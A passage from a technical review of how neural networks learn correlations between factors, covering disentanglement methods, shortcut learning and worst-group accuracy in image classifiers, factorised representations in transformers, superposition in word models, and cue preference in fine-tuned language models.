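HFS improved the score in every row, so it clearly helps with separation in general, but it is less certain that it separates the *correlated* factors. With one, two or three correlated pairs, it always scores below the hypothetical model that mixes every correlated pair. The gains in these rows, 9 to 12 points, are also smaller than the 20 points without any correlation, and could come entirely from the uncorrelated factors. Roth and colleagues show pictures from their best runs in which HFS separates factors that β-VAE had mixed, but pairwise scores over all the runs would be stronger evidence.

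There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, because the penalty could encourage mixing when the correlation is this strong. At σ = 0.1, every combination is possible, but those more than half the range away from the diagonal have less than four millionths of the weight of those on it, so a batch of 64 pictures fills only a narrow band along the diagonal. Codes that run along and across this band would have a nearly factorised support, whereas codes for the separate factors would leave two large corners empty.

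Roth and colleagues also chose the best settings for each correlation, apparently by their scores on the uncorrelated test data. Someone training without labels could not do this. The Hausdorff distance on the training data is a partial substitute. It needs no labels and tended to be lower for models with better DCI scores, though this link was weaker when the training correlation was strong.

### Recombining codes from two pictures

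*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* also builds on factorised support, but tests recombined codes by decoding them. The method encodes two pictures, takes some codes from one and the rest from the other, and decodes the mixture. A frozen diffusion model (a type of image generator), trained beforehand on the same dataset, is used to measure how realistic the new picture is. The method then encodes the new picture, and another loss penalises differences between the resulting codes and those that produced it.

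The method's average DCI score on Shapes3D is 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one to three correlated pairs. The averages for the correlated settings are imprecise because each comes from only three training runs. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the 95% interval for one pair is 0.80 ± 0.20, so the score may have fallen a lot or not at all. For three pairs, the interval is 0.80 ± 0.06. This is well above 0.61, the score of a model that mixes all three pairs, so the method probably separated at least some of them.

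That is encouraging, but it does not show robustness. The paper does not state whether the test data were balanced, and the experiment includes no other methods. The score for three pairs is far above the 48% that β-VAE with HFS reached, but the new method's much more powerful decoder may account for some of the difference.

The paper explains the result by arguing that its objective does not penalise correlated factors. This explanation is doubtful if the diffusion model also learned from the correlated pictures. Swapping well-separated codes would then often produce combinations almost absent from those pictures, such as a large object at the smallest angle. The diffusion model should assign these a low probability, which would penalise separation much as the likelihood does in Proposition 1. The method can avoid this only if the diffusion model generalises to new combinations.

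### Identifying dependent factors

Theorists have recently studied when data are enough to determine factors that may depend on each other. There are now several partial answers, although Łazęcka and Szczurek, writing in August 2026, still call separating correlated factors relatively underexplored.

Independent component analysis is the classical tool for linear mixtures. It recovers independent sources from several measurements that each combine them. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) relaxes the assumption of independence to *pairwise mean independence*, meaning that the average of one source does not change with the value of another. Height and foot length fail this condition, because taller people have longer feet on average. The paper proves that the condition is enough to recover the sources and that no weaker condition of this kind is. In simulations,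 forcing the sources to be fully independent could make the estimates worse.

Data from several populations can make up for this. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) allows arbitrary dependence between the components, whereas earlier methods for several domains assumed that the components were at least uncorrelated within each domain. For height and foot length, the domains might be separate samples of men, women and children. The method still requires the measurements to be linear mixtures, which pictures generally are not.

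*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that non-linear data can determine the underlying factors, up to their order and the scale of each one, even if the factors are dependent. The proof assumes that each factor changes the data in a direction orthogonal to the effects of the others, that every combination of factor values is possible, and that some further smoothness conditions hold. Experiments with normalising flows, a type of invertible network, support the theory.

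Their example is the position of a ball on a rectangular field. Distance and angle from the centre describe it as completely as the two ordinary coordinates do, but some distances are possible only at certain angles, while the ordinary coordinates can take any combination of values. Requiring every combination to be possible also rules out the sum and difference of height and foot length when both have limited ranges.

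Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it is compatible with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which rules out disentanglement only without further assumptions. Real factors may not meet the new assumptions. For example, a person's height and foot length both change the outline of the feet in a photograph, so their effects are unlikely to be exactly orthogonal. Like HFS, the theory also relies on combinations of factor values that may be nearly absent from a strongly correlated dataset.

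In *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) look for sudden jumps in how common a factor's values are, instead of assuming factorised support. For example, if an army accepts only recruits taller than 160 cm, the number of soldiers drops abruptly at that height, whatever their foot length. A smooth, invertible transformation can bend this edge but not remove it. Their method, Cliff, trains the codes to have such edges and to keep each edge at the same value of its own code, whatever the values of the other codes.

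The theory behind Cliff guarantees that it recovers the interval a value falls in, such as above or below 160 cm, but not the exact value. This weaker guarantee allows correlated factors and almost any smooth transformation. Barin Pacela and colleagues report that Cliff beat the methods they compared it with on all their disentanglement benchmarks. However, Cliff works only if the edges exist, and the Gaussian distributions of height and foot length in the earlier example have none.

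## Results for image classifiers

Unlike autoencoders, which must find the factors without labels, classifiers are trained with labels for at least one factor. The Gaussian example showed that labels do not prevent a learned correlation, and Funke and colleagues tested whether this is also true for images.

### Occluded digits and smiling faces

Each picture in the digit experiment shows two handwritten digits side by side, each a 3 or an 8. In the training data, matching pairs are more common than mixed ones. Patches hide parts of the digits, which makes a 3 and an 8 easy to confuse. The patches are grey because black ones would blend into the background, and a partly covered 8 could then look exactly like a clean 3.

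The encoder is a small network with 50 units per layer. It turns each picture into ten numbers, five for each digit, and a linear readout predicts each digit from its five numbers. Funke and colleagues compared ordinary training with two constraints from the Gaussian example. The first makes the two sets of numbers independent, and the second makes them independent only among pictures with the same value of a factor.

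With little occlusion, ordinary training did well whatever the correlation in the test set. With more occlusion and a strong training correlation, its accuracy depended heavily on how the digits were paired in the test set. Conditional independence kept accuracy much more stable, but full independence did not solve the problem.

For a more realistic test, they used their CelebA faces, in which being male was correlated with smiling. They added no noise because the photographs and labels already contain some, and they chose the learning rates using validation data with the same correlation as the training data. The table gives the error rates at a correlation of 0.8, where most of the men smile and most of the women do not.

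| Training objective | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| Independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| Conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

These rates also give the average error at other test correlations. If both factors are evenly split, the averages are as follows.

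| Training objective | Correlation 0.8 | Balanced | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 23% | 37% |
| Independence | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Conditional independence | 10% | 16% | 21% |

The model trained for full independence does better when the correlation is reversed. This fits the Gaussian example, where the same constraint replaced a positive learned correlation with a negative one. A researcher who tested only on reversed data would have ranked this model first.

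Funke and colleagues conclude that conditional independence can largely eliminate the gap in error between correlated and shifted data. On these faces, it reduced the rise in error between correlated and balanced data by about two-thirds, from 15 points to 5. The remaining 5 points may reflect a learned correlation or the small number of non-smiling men in the training data.

They also scored encoders with only two codes on balanced data. DCI disentanglement rose from 0.46 with ordinary training to 0.81 with the conditional independence objective. The BetaVAE score was a perfect 1.0 for all three objectives, even though their error rates clearly differed.

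### Which factor a classifier relies on

In the digit experiment, both factors are of the same kind. When the factors are of different kinds, a classifier often relies more on one of them. Three properties of a factor affect which one it relies on more: how well the factor predicts the label, how easily the network can extract it, and how early in training the network learns it.

Scimeca and colleagues added four colours to dSprites and trained networks on pictures in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer relied almost entirely on colour, and scored close to chance when the test labels followed any other factor. A ResNet-20 also relied mainly on colour, but picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied mainly on scale.

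To measure how complex each factor is, the researchers looked for the smallest ResNet-20 that could learn it with under 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even the largest network they tried, with 273,000 parameters, could not learn orientation. This order matches the networks' preferences, but four factors are limited evidence for a general law.

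Their explanation is that simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to reach one. As evidence, they trained networks to use a less preferred factor, shifted the weights at random, and trained them again on the perfectly correlated data. With larger shifts, the networks switched to using colour. Networks that already used colour kept using it even after large shifts.

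Hermann and Lampinen tested ease against predictiveness in an experiment with strings of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16 digits, while the difficult feature in the other 16 required a non-linear calculation. They kept the rate at which the difficult feature matched the label at 90% and varied the easy feature's rate between 50% and 100%.

When the easy feature was 80% accurate, the network preferred it to the difficult one, which made the network less accurate than it could have been. If the two features err independently, the best rule is to follow the difficult one whenever they disagree, which gives 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for the easy feature alone. The network had enough data to learn the difficult feature, since it did so from the same 256 examples when the easy one was less reliable. When the network did not use the difficult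 feature, even non-linear probes could not recover it well.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) generalises this trade-off using artificial data in which a feature's predictivity and "availability" can be set separately. It finds that a model can rely more on a highly available feature than on a more predictive one. Its theory predicts this bias for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), but not for a linear network. In natural images, common vision models relied on features outside the object of interest more than the statistics of the data justified.

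### The order of learning

Even a linear model can pass through a stage in which it uses the wrong factor. Suppose one input encodes shape as +1 or −1, and another encodes colour on a scale three times as large. Colour and shape have a correlation of 0.8, and the label is the shape. Write the prediction as a × colour + b × shape, with both factors counted as ±1. If training starts from zero and takes very small gradient steps, the weights change at the rates

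da/dt = 9 × [0.8(1 − b) − a]

db/dt = (1 − b) − 0.8a

The 9 is the square of colour's scale. At first a rises quickly, reaching 0.66 while b is 0.17, so the model classifies every picture by colour. Then a falls and b keeps rising. The model starts to classify by shape when b overtakes a, which takes about 4.4 times as long as a took to peak. Until then, the model's accuracy is 90% on correlated data and 50% on balanced data. With enough training, a reaches 0 and b reaches 1.

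If both inputs had the same scale, b would be larger than a from the start. If the correlation were perfect, the model would stop at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 and permanently classify by colour, because colour would match the label in every training picture. The claim that linear networks have no such bias therefore holds only if the data include some exceptions to the correlation and the model trains long enough to learn from them.

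The equations also show that the three properties are not independent, since colour's weight initially grows in proportion to its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a similar pattern in trained models, using its own measure of availability. A stronger correlation made the biasing factor more available. On Waterbirds, the network learned a biasing label faster than the type of bird, and that label had higher availability. When several biasing factors are present, however, the measure can miss those that the network learns later.

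### Where the experiments agree and conflict

Hermann and Lampinen found that networks prefer colour to shape, as did Scimeca and colleagues, and each group found a simple measurement that predicts the preference. Hermann and Lampinen measured how well a feature can be recovered from an untrained network, while Scimeca and colleagues measured the size of network needed to learn it. These measurements may not always agree. Scimeca and colleagues' experiment with shifted weights ranked shape above scale, the reverse of the order in the networks' predictions.

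The two papers also measured different parts of the model. Scimeca and colleagues scored predictions, so a network that performed at chance on shape may still have encoded it. Hermann and Lampinen trained probes on the networks' internal representations and found that factors the networks didn't use for their predictions were often weakened but still partly recoverable.

Results conflict most clearly on texture. Networks trained on Hermann and Lampinen's artificial pictures preferred shape to texture, but networks trained on ImageNet usually prefer texture. The difference may arise because texture was the hardest factor to recover from untrained networks in the artificial pictures. If so, a ranking such as "colour, then shape, then texture" applies only to a particular set of pictures, not to neural networks in general.

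In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces, networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age, but no factor dominated the way colour had.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) reports results for a version of Waterbirds in which every water bird in the training data is on water and every land bird is on land. Ordinary training averaged 69.3% accuracy at recognising the bird and 83.3% at recognising the background. The training labels are the same for both tasks, so the two results in effect score nearly the same model on two factors. If bird and background are mismatched in half of the test pictures and the model gets the rest right, it followed the background in roughly 61% to 67% of the mismatched pictures.

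### Correlations, rare values and unseen values

A correlation is only one way in which training and test data can differ. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) compares many training methods under three kinds of shift:

- **Spurious correlation.** Both colours are common, but most triangles are red.
- **Low-data drift.** Blue objects of every shape are rare.
- **Unseen data.** The training set has no blue objects at all, which is the extreme case of low-data drift.

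To study correlations, the researchers trained on all the correlated examples and added varying numbers of uncorrelated ones. The most consistent gains came from CycleGAN, a network that translates pictures from one style to another and can repaint a red triangle blue. Standard image augmentation, which alters training pictures at random, and pretraining on ImageNet also helped consistently. When some values were rare, ImageNet pretraining helped most consistently, while CycleGAN, standard augmentation and most methods designed for new domains gave smaller gains.

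CycleGAN's advantage under correlation makes sense because repainting objects produces combinations that are rare in the biased training set, making the set more balanced. However, the researcher must know which factor to change, and a translation network trained on correlated pictures may change other things too.

*An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) examines pretrained models in more detail and finds that ordinary training with augmentation is a strong baseline if the pretrained model suits the task. Group DRO was also competitive on correlated data. These results are useful for building a classifier, but the pretraining makes them less informative about what a network learns from biased data.

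Surner and colleagues show that a small number of edited pictures may be enough to reduce a classifier's reliance on a biasing factor. Their method adds pairs of training pictures that differ only in that factor, such as the same bird on land and on water, and penalises differences in how the model reaches its prediction for each. On a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background are perfectly correlated, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 37.9% to 86.3% with 124 pairs, and to 83.9% with 40. The pairs include the combinations of bird and background missing from the original data, so the model no longer learns from perfectly correlated data alone.

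On CelebA, Surner and colleagues used an image generator to change each person's apparent gender while keeping the hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7% with 1,208 pairs, but varied widely between runs (standard deviation 8.1 points). They attribute the smaller gain partly to the edits, which often changed the hairstyle or left visible traces. Backgrounds are much easier to change without altering anything else in the image.

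### Worst-group accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent work on classifiers uses Waterbirds and CelebA, and sorts methods by whether they need *group labels*, which record the biasing factor as well as the class. In the table, the figures for PDE and SCER come from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026).

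| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| GEORGE | Nowhere | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ExMap | Nowhere | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification trees (NCT) | Nowhere | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Validation | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% |
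| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| PDE | Training | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| SCER | Training | 91.2% | 91.4% |

With group labels, the best methods exceed 91% on both datasets. Surner and colleagues report that DKT, which also uses group labels, reaches 92.3% on CelebA. Without group labels, the best figures are 92.5% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, so labels still seem to help on CelebA but not on Waterbirds. Differences of a few points mean little, since many figures come from earlier papers with different set-ups. For example, Group DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds is 90.7% in Garg and colleagues' table but 78.6% in the SCER paper.

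SCER uses the labels to find two directions in the representation. One is the average difference between pictures of the same class with different backgrounds, and the other is the average difference between pictures of different classes with the same background. A penalty trains the final layer to rely less on the background direction and more on the class direction.

Methods without group labels must infer which examples belong to the rare groups. GEORGE does this by clustering an ordinary model's representations, and ExMap by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced its predictions. NCT relies on which examples a classifier learns first. It trains the classifier briefly, divides each class into examples the classifier got right and examples it got wrong, and then trains separate outputs for the two parts.

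Garg and colleagues calculate how well this should work if the model first learns to go by the biasing factor. Let ρ be the share of examples in which that factor matches the class, and ε the share of predictions that do not follow it. The rare groups' share of the model's errors is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the rare groups make up 5% of the data but 72% of the errors. In practice, NCT's branches for difficult examples received 82% of the land birds on water and 73% of the blond men. The approach fails if the rare examples are easy to learn, since the model then makes few errors on them.

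Higher worst-group accuracy often comes with lower average accuracy. On CelebA, NCT's average accuracy is 88.4%, compared with 95.7% for ordinary training. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the combinations that are rare in the training data occur where the model is used, and how much errors on them matter.

### Selecting training examples

Removing examples from a training set also changes its correlations, sometimes unintentionally. Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked examples by difficulty, measured as the distance between a trained model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. They then trained new models on 40% of the data, chosen in different ways. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

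| Examples kept | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| Random, with groups as equal as possible | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Most difficult | 74.6% | 38.3% |
| Easiest | 30.2% | 79.0% |

On Waterbirds, the difficult examples include many birds on unusual backgrounds, so keeping them weakens the correlation, while keeping only easy examples strengthens it. On CelebA the result is reversed, and class balancing may be the reason. Dharmasiri and colleagues tried to keep equal numbers from each class, and only about 15% of CelebA faces are blond, so a 40% subset might contain nearly all the blond faces under any selection rule. The rule would then mainly determine which non-blond faces remain. Keeping the difficult ones, such as people with light brown hair, could make the model predict "blond" less often, which would hurt accuracy on blond men.

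Balancing the groups does not guarantee good worst-group accuracy. When Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of examples from each group in small subsets of Waterbirds and of one version of UrbanCars, choosing the hardest examples in each group gave similar or worse worst-group accuracy than choosing at random. Very hard examples may be mislabelled or too unusual for the model to learn much from them. Selecting by difficulty also did badly in very small subsets, even when it greatly reduced the correlation.

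### Scaling vision-language models

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) examined whether larger models trained on more varied data rely less on such correlations. They tested 194 public CLIP-style models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These models have one encoder for images and another for text. To classify a picture without further training, they compare it with descriptions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair" and select the closest match.

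The table shows how strongly two properties of the models correlated with accuracy (Spearman's rank correlation).

| | ImageNet, overall accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size was almost unrelated to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, which has two biasing factors. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% scored 86.4% and 31.2%, respectively, on its worst group.

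Larger models are often trained on more data, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image encoder changed. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average across all 26. On the worst groups in CelebA and UrbanCars, it did worse by an average of 0.6 and 4.2 points respectively. The larger model did better in 12 of the UrbanCars comparisons and the smaller one in 13, so the UrbanCars average is weak evidence that size does harm and better evidence that it does not reliably help.

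The choice of training data seems to matter more. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about 2 billion captioned images, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars' worst group, while those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but these averages cover different kinds of model. Their comparisons between models with matching designs also favor curated data.

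The study tests models on balanced data but does not train them on deliberately biased data. Nobody controlled the correlations in the web data that these models learned from, and there is no reference model trained without those correlations. A model may do badly on country cars in cities because it learned to associate cars with places, or because "a photo of a jeep car" describes the pictures poorly. To find out whether scale reduces learned correlations, researchers would have to train small and large models on the same captioned images, once with a chosen correlation and once without it.

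## Results for sequence and language models

Researchers have to generate sequences themselves to know every factor in them. Shai and colleagues did this to find out whether transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent each factor separately.

### Five hidden processes in one stream

The training data come from five random processes that run side by side. At each step, three of the processes each produce one of three symbols, and the other two each produce one of four. The model receives each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations as a single token, and nothing in the token shows that it stands for five symbols. The model's task is to predict the next token.

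To predict well, the model has to estimate the factors, which are the hidden states of the processes, from the tokens so far. Each estimate takes two numbers, so separate estimates take 10 dimensions in total, compared with 242 for a joint estimate.

The separate estimates are enough if the processes are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once someone has seen the tokens, learning the true state of one process doesn't help them infer the state of another. Shai and colleagues give an example with two processes that have two states each, here called "resting" and "ready". A resting process always produces a 1, then becomes ready with some probability, say one half. A ready process is equally likely to produce a 0 and return to resting or to produce a 1 and stay ready. A process that has just produced a 0 is therefore resting. If it then produces one, two or three 1s in a row, the probability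 that it is ready is 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4, respectively.

The tokens A, B, C and D stand for the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the sequence A, C, D, the first process produces 0, 1, 1 and the second produces 0, 0, 1, so the first is ready with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/2. The probability that both are ready is the product, 1/3. These two probabilities are enough to work out the probabilities of all four combinations.

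An observer can still update the two estimates separately if one process influences the other. Suppose the second process's rules depend on what the first has just produced. The token shows what the first produced, so the observer knows which rules applied. The estimates may be correlated across many sequences, but within any one sequence the probability of a combination is still the product of the separate probabilities.

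Noise in the tokens breaks conditional independence. Suppose each token has a 20% chance of being swapped for one of the other three, and the first token an observer sees is A. Both processes are resting if the A is genuine, but if it is noise, the observer has learned little about either. Each process then has a 70% probability of resting, but the probability that both are resting is 56%, not the 50% that multiplying the two would give. One probability for each process is therefore no longer enough to describe what the observer believes.

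In the noise-free experiment with five processes, 95% of the variance in the model's activations took up about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. A factorised representation would need 10 dimensions and a joint one 135 (fewer than its full 242 because many of them vary little). The main model had only 120 dimensions, so it could not have held the joint representation. A model with 480 dimensions provides better evidence, because it was large enough for the joint representation and still factorised.

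Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time and added up the dimensions that each of the five needed. The total was 14, while all five together needed 12, so the subspaces were nearly at right angles. The separation began in the embedding, the table that converts tokens into vectors. The embedding used about 12 dimensions, the number required to identify the five symbols separately. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, factorised less sharply. One with 64 dimensions used about 16.

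### Whether dimension counts prove factorisation

The five processes in that experiment were independent, so the experiment could not reveal a learned correlation. Shai and colleagues came closer to a biased training set by using a chain of processes, in which the symbols from earlier processes change the rules of later ones. The number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell to 10, and a linear regression could recover all five estimates from the activations.

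However, as the example of height and foot length showed, a variance count depends on the data as well as the model. Take two processes with two states each, and let m be the difference between the estimated probabilities of a process's two states. The joint probabilities vary along three perpendicular directions, in proportion to m₁, m₂ and m₁m₂. If the two estimates are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of s, the variances along these directions are in the ratio

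s² : s² : s⁴

The third direction has a third of the variance when s = 1 but only 4% when s = 0.3. At s = 0.3, a model with a complete joint representation would therefore appear to need only two dimensions to reach the 95% threshold, the same as a factorised model. Correlation between the estimates would lower the count further.

Researchers should therefore calculate the factorised and joint predictions from the same sequences as the model's own count. For the chain, the paper gives the sizes of the two spaces, 10 and 242, but no 95% count for joint estimates on the chain's data. That count is probably well above 10, since it was 135 for independent processes.

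There is also less evidence about the chain's subspaces. Varying one process at a time does not work for the chain, because a change in one process affects those after it. Shai and colleagues recommend finding the subspaces by regression in such cases, but they do not report overlaps for the chain.

A model could store its estimates of two processes in orthogonal subspaces and still have learned a correlation between them. In the chain, a good model should change its estimate of the second process when the first produces a different symbol. A balanced test would give the trained model sequences from independent processes and measure how much its estimates still depend on the rules that generated the training data.

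*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) includes several of the missing checks. The researchers trained transformers on the behaviour of artificial agents that respond to one another. They also proved that the estimates for such agents can stay separate if the estimates start out uncorrelated and the model sees everything the agents do. In one experiment, the agents played "telephone", each passing its output to the next. The researchers calculated both predictions from the sequences they used to test the model.

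| Agents | Dimensions of the joint space | Joint dimensions for 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 728 | 19 |
| 4 | 6,560 | 52 |
| 5 | 59,048 | 124 |

The size of the joint space greatly overstates the number of dimensions one would observe, but the conclusion still holds under the fairer comparison. The transformers matched the factorised prediction to within one dimension, while the joint representation needed 2.5 to 11 times as many dimensions.

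Ehrlich and colleagues also edited the representation directly. With two agents, they replaced the model's estimate for one agent with the estimate from a different sequence. The edit closed about 98% of the gap, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the model's original prediction and the one the new estimate implied. The model therefore used these subspaces to make its predictions. Edits steered the model less well on some other processes.

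Hiding one agent's outputs from the model had a similar effect to noise. In an experiment with two other agents, the ideal estimates needed 8 dimensions when everything was visible and about 22 when one agent's outputs were hidden. The transformers used an average of 16 dimensions in the first case, twice as many as necessary, and 27 in the second. The count rose in all ten comparisons, as predicted.

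### A low count early in training

Shai and colleagues also trained models on noisy tokens, replacing 0.1% to 50% of them at random. In every run, the count fell to about 10 within a few hundred training steps. It stayed low when there was little noise but later rose when there was more. They conclude that transformers tend to factorise even when this makes predictions worse.

The early fall in the count is weaker evidence for the claimed preference than it appears. In the noise-free run, the count dropped below 10 before the factorised structure appeared, so a low count can mean that the model has learned only a few large patterns so far. The linear classifier in the previous section went through a similar stage, when it used colour because colour had the larger scale. Noise also makes the tokens less informative, which reduces s in the calculation above and lowers the count for a joint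 representation too. Measuring the overlaps between subspaces when the count reaches 10 would be a better test.

### Words arranged by the company they keep

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the opposite arrangement in models of word occurrence. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of these 10,000 words occurred in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. An autoencoder then compressed each record into a much shorter code, often of 1,000 numbers or fewer, and reconstructed the record from that code.

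With more words than dimensions, the words cannot all have directions at right angles. Storing features in this way is called *superposition*. If fⱼ is 1 when word j is present and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is its direction in the code, the reconstruction of word i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where ReLU turns negative values into zero and bᵢ is a constant. The sum is the influence of all the other words. The factor wᵢ · wⱼ does the same job as the weight on the other measurement in the Gaussian example, so it is a learned correlation that researchers can read from the model.

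Earlier accounts treated this influence as noise for the ReLU to remove. Prieto and colleagues show that it can help when words are correlated. Each month's name occurs most often near those of neighboring months, so January occurs near February and December more often than near August. When the researchers plotted the months' learned directions on their two main principal components, the months formed a circle in calendar order. The raw word counts gave the same circle. "Christmas" lay close to "December", and the presence of "December" helped the model reconstruct "Christmas".

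The clearest example is "Beatles". In ordinary text, the model explained more than half of the variance in whether this word occurred, but it explained almost none when the researchers gave it the word alone. The word's usual neighbours improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out samples that contained it. Testing on the word alone is close to testing without the correlation, although an isolated word is also a very unusual input for this model.

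Prieto and colleagues note that the influence of other words will fit the signal less well if the correlations in the test data differ from those in training. They did not test this on a balanced set, which for the word model would draw each word independently at its usual frequency. The "size" representation of height and foot length, which a one-dimensional linear autoencoder would learn, shows how large the effect could be. The variance it explains falls from 90% to 50% on balanced data, and would fall to 10% if the correlation were reversed.

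Whether correlated features share directions depends on how scarce dimensions are. The ReLU autoencoder was trained on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than 6 dimensions, it learned a circle. With 6 to 10, it placed features in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12, each feature had its own direction and the circle disappeared. In the word model, the months separated at a smaller code size than Roman numerals did, so one network can keep some correlated factors apart while others share directions.

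*Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, also encourages features to share dimensions. The squared weights sum to d if d features each have a direction of length 1, but only to m if all the features are projected onto m shared dimensions. Words formed clusters by meaning when the code had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. The ridge penalty had a similar effect in the Gaussian example.

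Even a striking shape in a model's representations may come from what the task requires rather than from a correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated, yet linear probes could read a map of the United States from the learned representations. The network needed coordinates for its task. Keeping only those coordinates left accuracy at 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. The circles that appear in networks trained on modular (clock-style) addition likewise come from the task. A reference model trained without the correlation would help show whether a shape comes from the correlation or the task.

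The task also affects whether correlated features move together or apart. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add up the evidence for several classes and choose the largest total. When the evidence for two classes tended to appear together, the network put those classes at right angles. This makes sense because the network must keep the two totals separate to compare them, whereas a network that must reconstruct a word can use its neighbours as evidence.

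Networks trained from different random starts were more alike when the correlations were stronger and more widespread. Stevinson and colleagues measured this with small changes to the input that make a network misclassify it. Changes designed for one network also worked on another 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs and 98% when all the classes were correlated in a ring.

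### How both results can hold

The models of hidden processes had far more dimensions than the factors needed, and the word models had far fewer. In the noise-free sequences, the tokens also contained all the usable evidence about each process, so mixing in the estimate of one process would not have improved the estimate of another.

In the word model, compression destroys part of the information about each word, and the word's neighbours help to replace it. For the same reason, the Gaussian model used foot length to predict height only when its measurements were noisy. The runs with noisy or hidden outputs lie between the two cases. In these runs, the state of one factor contains information about another that the model cannot get elsewhere, and the transformers eventually used more dimensions, as they would need to do to track the dependence.

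Large language models probably do both, since they have thousands of dimensions but many more things to represent. Neither set of experiments used a pretrained language model, so they do not show how common learned correlations are in one. They do suggest looking for such correlations among factors that are rare, hard to infer or crowded together.

### Ambiguous training text

Researchers rarely know all the factors in real text, so they usually pick two cues and study the model's predictions. They fine-tune a language model (train it further) on examples where both cues indicate the same answer, then test it on examples where the cues indicate different answers.

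Warstadt and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Learning Which Features Matter* to compare grammatical cues with superficial ones. For example, every training sentence labeled "yes" might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contain the word "the", while each test sentence had only one of the two. As with the image classifiers, a model could encode a cue without using it. Models pretrained on relatively little text could already represent the grammatical cues, but they needed far more pretraining before they began to prefer them to the superficial ones.

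In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering and colleagues (2021) varied how many training examples separated the two cues. Whether a model used the intended cue depended on that number and on how easily a probe could extract each cue before fine-tuning. When the intended cue was hard to extract, the model needed more such examples. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar trade-off between ease of extraction and predictiveness in experiments with images and binary strings.

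More recent work applies the design to models that write whole answers. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces a verbal habit of Tülu 3, an open language model, to its fine-tuning data. The model tends to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part maths problems, and the training answers to such problems often contained the phrase. The researchers retrained the model with different numbers of these examples, with and without the phrase. When no example contained it, the model never used it, so the habit did not come from pretraining. This model serves as the reference. In the other models, the rate of the phrase at test time changed with the mixture of examples, which makes a chance association very unlikely.

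### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Two groups independently proposed weakening such correlations by changing the prompts instead of the answers. In their method, *inoculation prompting*, the training prompts include an added instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and the test prompts do not.

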